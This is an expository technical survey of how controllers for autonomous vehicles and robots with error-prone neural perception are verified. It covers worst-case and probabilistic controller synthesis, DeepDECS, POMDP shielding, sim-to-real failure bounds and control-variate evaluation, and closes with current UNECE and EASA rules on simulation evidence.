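Suppose a vehicle approaches a place where there may be an obstacle. Its perception network checks three times and misses a real obstacle with probability 0.1 each time. After the third check, the vehicle has to stop or drive on, and it must never hit an obstacle.

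**Any error is possible.** The environment can put an obstacle on the road and make the network report "clear" three times. The controller cannot distinguish this from an empty road, so it has to stop even after three "clear" reports. It also has to stop if any report mentions an obstacle, so only a controller that always stops can win. Lowering the network's miss rate would not change this, because the game allows a miss whether its probability is one in ten or one in a million.

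If the network never misses three times in a row, three consecutive "clear" reports prove that the road is empty. A controller now wins if it drives on after three such reports and stops otherwise.

**The misses are random and independent.** The network misses an obstacle all three times with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the same driving controller hits one obstacle in a thousand. If there is an obstacle on 1% of approaches, it collides on one approach in 100,000. The designer can calculate that a fourth look would make collisions ten times rarer, and decide whether this is worth the delay.

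The first case also occurs in practice. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* describes a test of a shield that tracks which states are possible given TaxiNet's reports, but not how likely they are. A state with probability 0.0001 therefore restricts the aircraft as much as one with probability 0.49. The shield found no winning starting point and blocked almost every run at the first step.

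### From a worst-case proof to a probability

A proof without probabilities still gives a probability bound if engineers can measure how often its assumption holds. Let A be the assumption and G the requirement, and suppose synthesis has proved that G holds on every run that satisfies A. Every run that violates G must then violate A as well. If A holds with probability at least 1 − d, it follows that

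P(G fails) ≤ P(A fails) ≤ d, and therefore P(G) ≥ 1 − d.

In the obstacle example, d is 0.001 and the bound equals the exact collision probability. The derivation does not require independent errors. In the earlier low-sun example, where misses cluster, the proof about the controller still holds, but with d = 0.017. Engineers should therefore count triple misses directly. To show with 95% confidence that d is at most 0.001, they need 2,995 independent obstacle encounters without a triple miss. The bound on G then holds with the same confidence.

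Geng and colleagues use this kind of argument for their racing car, where A is the statement that the perception error stays within its conformal bounds.

The bound can be loose because it counts every violation of A as a failure. In the earlier shutdown example, where A is "*warn* occurs before *shutdown*", it guarantees a success probability of only 0.8, well below the true 0.98.

Engineers who simulate the whole vehicle to measure A could instead count violations of G in the same runs, and the resulting bound would be at least as good. Measuring A is more useful when it is easier than measuring G. For example, engineers can use recordings of approaches to real obstacles to measure how often a network misses the obstacle three times in a row, without simulating a collision. However, the recordings must resemble what the camera will capture under the new controller.

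Many assumptions apply to every step, such as "the position error is always below one metre". If such an assumption fails with probability q in each step, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ for independent violations. For violations that depend on each other in any way, the union bound gives an upper limit of nq. With q = 0.001:

| Steps | Probability of a violation, if independent | Upper limit for any dependence |
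|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 100% |

If the violations all fall in the same few runs, the probability can stay as low as 0.1% however long the run is.

The obstacle example has the same problem. A vehicle that hits one obstacle in a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one collision over a thousand obstacles. Reducing this to 1% requires the probability of missing an obstacle on every look to fall to about 0.00001. That would take five independent looks with a miss rate of 10% each, or three with a miss rate of about 2% each.

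### DeepDECS

Worst-case synthesis requires someone to choose an assumption that the network usually satisfies. A method called DeepDECS instead puts the network's measured error rates into the model and searches for controllers with good probabilities. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, and a fuller account followed in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024). It has four inputs:

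- a trained network that sorts situations into classes;
- a test set that represents the conditions of use;
- a Markov chain that describes the system with perfect perception and contains unknown probabilities for the controller's choices;
- the requirements, which consist of limits that the controller must respect and quantities to optimise.

Engineers also choose one or more quick checks that indicate whether a prediction is likely to be correct. Calinescu and colleagues use two. A prediction passes the confidence check if the network, after calibration, assigns it a probability of at least 0.8. It passes the robustness check if no change to the input smaller than a set size would alter it. The checks run on the test set and again during operation, so the controller can treat a doubtful prediction differently from a reliable one.

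The first case study is a robot that moves between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course. DeepDECS makes a separate error table for each combination of check results. With the confidence check alone, the 49,000 test cases give these counts:

| True situation | "Collision", check passed | "Clear", check passed | "Collision", check failed | "Clear", check failed |
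|---|---|---|---|---|
| collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
| no collision course | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities for the model. A robot on a collision course, for example, receives a "clear" report that passes the check with probability 180/5,621 = 3.2%. (The worked example in the 2024 paper divides by separate totals for passed and failed checks, which makes the probabilities in each row add up to 2. The paper's general formula is correct.)

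DeepDECS then adds these probabilities to the Markov chain. Each state of the new chain records the robot's state, the true situation, the network's output, the check results and the controller's last decision. It also records whether the robot, the perception system or the controller acts next. The true situation determines whether a collision occurs, but the controller can base its decisions only on what it can observe.

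Finally, a search tries different values for the unknown probabilities and keeps the *Pareto-optimal* controllers. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other can improve on it in one objective without doing worse in another.

### What the checks gain for the robot

In the robot's model, another agent is nearby 80% of the time, and a quarter of these agents are on a collision course. The robot can travel to the next waypoint, which takes about 10 seconds, or wait for 5 seconds and look again. Its probability of avoiding a collision must be at least 0.9 (0.75 in the 2022 version). Within that limit, the search varies each waiting probability in steps of 0.1 to find the best trade-offs between safety and travel time.

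Applying the published counts and times to this model gives the following results for a few simple controllers:

| When the robot waits | Probability of a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| never | 20% | 10.5 s |
| after every "collision" report | 2.8% | 12.3 s |
| after every "collision" report and every "clear" report that fails the check | 1.2% | 14.0 s |
| after every "collision" report and a random 83% of "clear" reports | 1.2% | 22.6 s |
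| whenever it really is on a collision course (perfect perception) | 0% | 11.2 s |

The third and fourth controllers are equally safe, but the fourth ignores the check and takes about 60% longer. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check, even a useless one, never makes the best available controllers worse, because a controller can ignore the result.

They measure the overall benefit by the average distance between the Pareto-optimal results and those for perfect perception. For the robot, this distance was 0.20 without checks, 0.14 with the confidence check, 0.13 with the robustness check and 0.11 with both. Each search took less than an hour on a laptop.

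In 2022, Calinescu and colleagues also ran the controllers in a simulator, on journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The average times and collision rates came closer to the predictions as the journeys got longer. This supports the Markov model, but it is not evidence about a real robot, because the network's training and test data came from the same simulator.

### Alerts for an inattentive driver

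The second case study concerns a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network uses eye movements, heart rate, skin response and data from the car to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller then chooses any combination of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. The data came from people in a driving simulator.

The search minimises the expected risk and nuisance scores over a 45-minute trip, which must not exceed 100 and 6,000 respectively. There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so a genetic algorithm evaluated up to 200,000 candidates, which took five hours on five processors. The average distance from the results for perfect perception was 300 without checks, 78 with the robustness check, 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both. Running both checks took about 110 milliseconds per prediction.

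Calinescu and colleagues also synthesised controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. For the driver, none of these controllers met both limits. For the robot, the predicted results differed considerably from the actual ones.

The controllers are correct by construction only within the Markov chain. DeepDECS treats the measured error rates as exact, as the TaxiNet model did, so the result has no confidence level. Calinescu and colleagues warn that the guarantee also depends on a representative test set, which would be lacking if, for example, an outdoor vision system trained in summer and operated in snow. The robot's model also assumes that every wait is followed by a new situation and a new prediction. If the same agent is still there and the network repeats its mistake, waiting helps less than the model predicts. The number of error tables doubles with each additional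 check.

### Recent synthesis methods for uncertain perception

DeepDECS controllers react to the latest report and its check results, but earlier reports can also contain useful information. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the controller receives only reports about the state and may base its decisions on all the reports received so far. No algorithm can solve every POMDP synthesis problem.

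Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) approach these problems in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* with a method inspired by L*, the algorithm that Feng and colleagues used to learn assumptions. The method uses sampling to answer queries about individual histories and a model checker to examine each proposed controller. It produces a controller with a formal guarantee if a finite automaton can represent the behaviour that the sampling suggests. The method solved some safety problems that remain difficult for existing formal tools.

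*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* describes a shield that keeps track of how likely each state is, using ranges instead of exact error rates. Suppose an aircraft is in state 1 with a probability between 40% and 60%, and otherwise in state 2. It then receives a report that has a probability of 70% to 90% in state 1 and 20% to 40% in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 is now at least

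0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%,

and at most 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when the required probability is 50% and blocks it when the required probability is 60%.

If each permitted action is safe with probability at least β, and a safe action keeps the system safe for the next step with probability at least γ, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. This bound holds at a confidence level, rather than with certainty, because the error ranges come from data. It falls quickly as H grows. Even with β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it is about 36% after 20 steps.

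In tests with TaxiNet's error rates, 25.5% of 20-step runs failed under this shield, and another 21.5% got stuck because the shield blocked every action. A simpler shield that used exact error rates had more failures (35.5%) but fewer stuck runs (15.5%). In a navigation task where 50 states produced only three different reports, using ranges cut failures from 16% to 6% but raised the share of stuck runs from 52% to 80%. Each figure comes from 200 runs. The method was too slow for the two other test problems, which had 82 and 344 states.

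Another approach has the network report a set of possible states and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses conformal prediction to choose the set. Its theorem about whole runs assumes perfect perception, and it leaves a guarantee for whole runs under imperfect perception to future work. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ and the system never gets stuck, the failure probability over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 96%. The later study compared the two approaches using simulated taxiing images. At its safest setting, the conformal shield led to failure in 12.5% of runs and left 85.5% stuck, so only 2% finished safely.

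To handle larger problems, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a POMDP into smaller models, computes their shields in parallel and shares information between them.

Other methods work with continuous positions and speeds. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) combines the controller, sensors and state estimator into one system whose only outside input is the perception error. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis then computes a continuous version of the winning states, which engineers can use to verify a controller or design a more robust one. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use probabilities instead. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, they add missed detections and measurement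 noise to a driving model and synthesise a controller that guarantees stability and a level of performance in that model.

### Simulation and synthesis compared

In the obstacle example, simulation counts a collision caused by a triple miss if it occurs in a sampled run. Worst-case synthesis rules out a triple miss by assumption, while probabilistic synthesis includes it in the calculated probability of 0.001.

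| | Verification by simulation | Worst-case synthesis | Probabilistic synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model required | a simulator and a distribution over scenarios | the possible moves of the system and its environment, with assumptions that limit them | a model with a probability, or a range of probabilities, for each random event |
| Learned parts | the actual network runs in the simulator | an assumption about its errors replaces the perception network | a table of error rates replaces the perception network |
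| Meaning of the guarantee | the failure probability in the simulated scenarios is below a limit, with a stated confidence | no run that satisfies the assumptions fails | the controller meets the required probability in the model, with a confidence level only if the error rates have one |
| Conservatism | low for frequent failures, but n clean runs cannot give a limit much below 3/n at 95% confidence | high, because a rare error counts as much as a common one | lower, but the result can be too optimistic if errors cluster |
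| Scale | works with large networks, but needs more runs as failures get rarer | does not depend on the size of the perception network, but becomes slow with many states | has the same limits on states, and more possible controllers to search |
| If an assumption fails | the limit may be wrong, for example if real traffic differs from the scenarios | the proof no longer applies, and the controller may take any action | the calculated probability may be too high or too low |

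## From simulated to real failure probability

A bound computed by simulation, such as the ones from ScenicProver, covers only the simulated system. The *simulation gap* is the difference between how the system behaves there and how it behaves in the world. Its parts need different corrections:

| Source of error | Example for a taxiing aircraft | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| wrong scenario frequencies | a third of the simulated runs are rainy, but it rains on a tenth of real ones | weather records for the airport |
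| wrong sensor images | the simulator draws rain but no drops on the lens | real pictures taken in rain |
| wrong physics or behaviour of others | simulated tyres grip a wet surface too well | track tests on a wet surface |
| missing situations | workers have painted over the centreline, which the program never generates | recordings of ordinary operations |

### The total variation bound

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Let P be the distribution of traces in the world, Q the distribution in the simulator and d the distance between them. Failure is one of the events that d covers, so

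|P(failure) − Q(failure)| ≤ d,

and the real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus d.

Suppose every run is smooth, rough or a failure. The proportions are 90%, 9% and 1% in the simulator, and 85%, 12% and 3% in the real world. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, (5 + 3 + 2)/2 = 5 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated failure probability gives an upper bound of 1% + 5% = 6% on the real failure probability, which is actually 3%.

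For rare failures, d dominates the result:

| Simulated failure probability | Distance d | Bound on the real failure probability | Bound divided by simulated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.1% | 11 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1.0001% | 10,001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 2 in a million | 2 |

In the third row, the simulation adds practically no information about the real failure probability. A better proof would not tighten the bound, because a world at the same distance of about 0.01 could match the simulator except in 1% of runs, all of which end in a crash.

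Engineers also cannot easily show that d is as small as in the last row. With only real runs as evidence, they would need about 1.5 million without a failure to rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure probability above 2 in a million. Those runs would bound the real failure probability without any simulator.

The distance also tends to grow with the length of a run. If the simulated and real distributions of starting states differ by at most d₀ in total variation, and the distributions of the next state given any current state differ by at most d₁, then the distributions of H-step traces differ by at most d₀ + H·d₁. With d₀ = 0, d₁ = 0.0001 and 20 steps per second, the limit for a 30-second run is 600 × 0.0001 = 6%. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) similarly splits the error in a system's expected cost into a part from the starting states and a part from the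 dynamics. It also points out that the gap is harmful only when the simulator is optimistic. A simulator harsher than the real world gives a valid but loose bound.

Engineers can make a weaker assumption than closeness of whole traces. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) gives each run a single cost and assumes that, for every threshold, the share of runs below it is at most α higher in the simulator than in the world. If the cost is stopping distance and α is 2%, a distance that 97% of simulated runs stay within is enough for at least 95% of real runs. Covering 99% of real runs in this way would require a distance that 101% of simulated runs stay within, which is impossible, so the weaker assumption has the same difficulty with rare events.

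### What reweighting can correct

Wrong scenario frequencies are the easiest of the four errors to correct, because importance sampling can reweight the simulated runs to match the real frequencies.

Suppose an aircraft fails in 60% of simulated runs with rain and 30% of those without. If it rains in a third of the runs, the program gives a failure probability of 40%. Reweighting the same runs for an airport where it rains a tenth of the time gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%, without any new simulation.

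Now suppose that real drops on the lens raise the failure rate in rain to 90%. The true failure probability is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%, but the reweighted result is still 33%, because the weights change how much each kind of condition counts and not the failure rate within it. Reweighting the images themselves would require the probability of each image in the world and in the simulator, which nobody can write down. If the simulator never renders drops on the lens, there are also no runs with drops to give a larger weight. A simulator whose light is too even can also miss the sequences of correlated errors that low sun causes.

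The same objection applies to situations missing from the scenario program. If they make up a share u of real runs, and nothing is known about how the system performs in them, the upper bound on the real failure probability has to include all of u. If about 30,000 independent recordings of real runs all match the scenario program, u is at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That limit is useful for a system that fails once in a hundred runs, but it is 100 times as large as a simulated failure probability of one in a million.

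### Measuring errors in the physics

Engineers can measure errors in the physics more directly by giving a real vehicle and its simulated copy the same command in the same state and comparing the results. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) does this for N randomly drawn pairs of state and command and records the largest difference. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new pair from the same distribution produces a larger difference with probability at most ε. This is the same formula as for clean runs, so 299 pairs are enough for ε = 1% at 95% confidence. Engineers can then check the controller against every disturbance up to the measured size.

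But the 1% refers to a single pair, and a run may contain hundreds. The controller may also steer the vehicle into the states where the simulator is least accurate. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) avoids the second problem with a limit that varies with the state and the command and holds over the whole state space at once. To cover the states between the samples, the method needs a bound on how fast the behaviour can change from one state to the next. Its confidence falls as the number of state variables grows. If there are four variables and the limit for each may be wrong with probability 2%, the union bound gives a confidence of at least 92% that all four limits are correct.

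Both methods compare states and commands. Neither says whether a perception network responds to a rendered image as it would to a photograph.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

One way to study all these errors together is to repeat simulated tests with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) did this at an industrial test site. The team wrote a Scenic program in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car and hesitates partway, varying when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. VerifAI generated test cases from the program and scored them in simulation. The team then chose seven, some safe in simulation and some not, and tested them in 23 runs on the track with a dummy as the pedestrian.

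| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 | 62.5% |
| safe | 15 | 1 | 14 | 93.3% |

The study supports using simulation to choose track tests, because a case that was unsafe in simulation was about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as one that was safe in simulation. But the samples are small, so the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are wide, at 24% to 91% for the agreement rate on unsafe cases and 68% to 99.8% for the rate on safe cases. The true uncertainty is larger still if repeated runs of one test case tend to have the same outcome.

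The results suggested that faults in the car's perception, prediction and planning were possible causes. The paths of the car and the pedestrian looked similar in simulation and on the track but differed measurably, including in how close the car came to the pedestrian. Repeated simulations of a single test case also varied, because the driving software is not deterministic, but these differences were smaller than those between simulation and track. A case close to the limit of what counts as safe can therefore switch between safe and unsafe without any large error in the simulator.

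For a failure probability, the single surprise among the safe cases matters most. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the two rates held for all scenarios, and that a car fails in 1% of simulated runs. It would then fail on the track in

0.01 × 5/8 + 0.99 × 1/15 = 7.2%

of runs, and more than nine tenths of those failures would come from runs that looked safe in simulation. A simulated failure probability of one in a million would barely lower this figure, to 6.7%. Fremont and colleagues picked their test cases and did not draw them at random, so the rates do not really carry over to other scenarios. But the arithmetic shows where real tests are most needed, which is among the many simulated runs where nothing went wrong.

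### Combining many simulations with a few real runs

If engineers have both kinds of run, they can use the real ones to correct the simulator's average. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use *control variates*, an old technique for reducing the random error of an estimate. They reconstruct n real drives in simulation, which gives a real measurement F and a simulated measurement G for each, and add k drives with a simulated measurement only. The estimate of the real average is

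(1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ,

where β is a number that sets how much weight the simulator gets.

Take β = 1. If the smallest gap to another car averages 12 metres over 1,000 simulations, and is on average half a metre smaller in 100 real drives than in their reconstructions, the estimate is 11.5 metres. A constant error in the simulator cancels out. What matters is whether F and G rise and fall together. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

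1 − (k/(k + n)) ρ²

times that of the plain average of the n real drives, where ρ is the correlation between F and G.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of correction to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. Their method is called SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, generated a 3D model of each from a photograph, and added as many as about 2,100 objects that existed only in simulation.

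Pairing is often impossible, for example because nobody recorded the exact starting positions. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a network to predict the real measurement from easily obtained information, such as the first camera image. The training data can come from simulators, other countries or older versions of the software. The predictor then replaces G, and real runs held out from training correct its errors.

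| Method and test | Runs of the expensive kind | Correlation | Gain over using those runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Val: nearest distance to another car at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | as precise as 807 real drives |
| Sim2Val: speed error of a four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |
| SureSim: arm trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% fewer real trials |
| SureSim: general-purpose arm controller, four positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% fewer real trials |
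| SureSim: the same, without the hardest position | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| X4Val: new version of a driving network | 200 | 0.83 | 38.4% lower variance |

(In the last row, detailed simulations stood in for real drives. The lower variance is worth about 62% more of them.)

The correlation can drop sharply after a small change in the test, as the two rows for the general-purpose controller show. A learned correction can sometimes restore it. For the four-legged robot, a function trained on 50 of the 200 paired runs raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. But those 50 runs could not also be used for the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to running about 6% more real tests. The paper's figure is 38%, which leaves out the runs used for training.

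The methods also differ in what they guarantee. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials. Badithela and colleagues warn that the control-variate intervals can be too narrow because they use a variance estimated from few pairs. In their tests, these intervals missed the true value more often as they added simulations. Two recent papers treat the problem as a series of bets on the next result. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) derives conditions under which bets informed by a simulator provably beat the plain average. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends this to confidence sequences, which stay valid whenever a team stops testing.

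### Why this helps little with rare failures

All the results in the table concern averages of quantities that vary from run to run, such as distances and partial scores. Failure is a yes-or-no outcome. If real and simulated failures are rare and equally frequent, ρ is approximately the share of real failures that also occur in the paired simulation. However many simulations the engineers add, they can reduce the number of real runs by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²):

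| Correlation | Largest possible reduction | Real runs to measure a one-in-a-million failure to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100 million |
| 0.61 | 1.6 times | 63 million |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 19 million |
| 0.99 | 50 times | 2 million |

The second row uses the correlation across the 23 track runs, in which failures were far from rare. Even the last row is out of reach for most test programmes. With fewer runs, the paired set will usually contain no real failure at all. Such a set holds no information about how many real failures the simulator misses, and an interval based on the observed variance can be far too narrow. Both Sim2Val and X4Val leave such *tail risks* to future work. They also require the runs in the final estimate to come from the conditions of actual use, so runs from a test fleet that seeks out difficult junctions would need reweighting.

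A simulator can rank controllers well and still underestimate how often they fail. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests a learned simulator, which generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to, on six robot controllers with 90 matched sessions each. The controllers' average predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, which shows that the simulator ranks them well. But a simulator that halved every failure rate would have a correlation of 1. The correlation also does not measure whether the same individual runs fail in simulation and in reality.

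Learned simulators may also be least accurate where failures occur. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing models often showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. The line fitted to their results gives a success rate of about 9% for a controller that never succeeds. The paper's new model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot. That error is acceptable for comparing controllers that often fail, but it is far larger than the failure probabilities that matter for a car.

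### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

Regulators have so far concentrated on whether a simulator is credible. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A Global Technical Regulation accompanies it. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, lists the main duties: a safety management system, validation by virtual, track and real-world tests, a documented safety case, and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road.

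UN News (2026) also reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed that month would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. This corresponds to the first step in any argument from simulation, stating which of the four errors the simulator may have.

The rules do not reduce safety to one number. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explained at a session in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a reading of the draft by the law firm Sidley, also finds no single performance threshold. None of these accounts mentions a compositional probability bound as a requirement or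 as accepted evidence. A manufacturer could presumably include one in its safety case, which is the kind of structured argument ScenicProver produces. The manufacturer would then have to defend the simulator, the scenario frequencies and every assumed contract to the assessor.

Aviation is at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a further draft of its guidance in June 2026. The November proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and networks trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The November proposal would probably cover a taxiing network that steers while a pilot supervises.

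In an overview for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Applicants should expect questions about how they selected and labelled their data, whether the data are representative, how robust the model is and whether validation covers abnormal and edge cases. They also have to link this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment and monitor the system for changes in the data after deployment. The overview mentions neither simulation nor probability bounds. A table of TaxiNet's errors could help answer the questions about performance and data, but the overview doesn't indicate that EASA would accept a failure probability computed from that table as sufficient.
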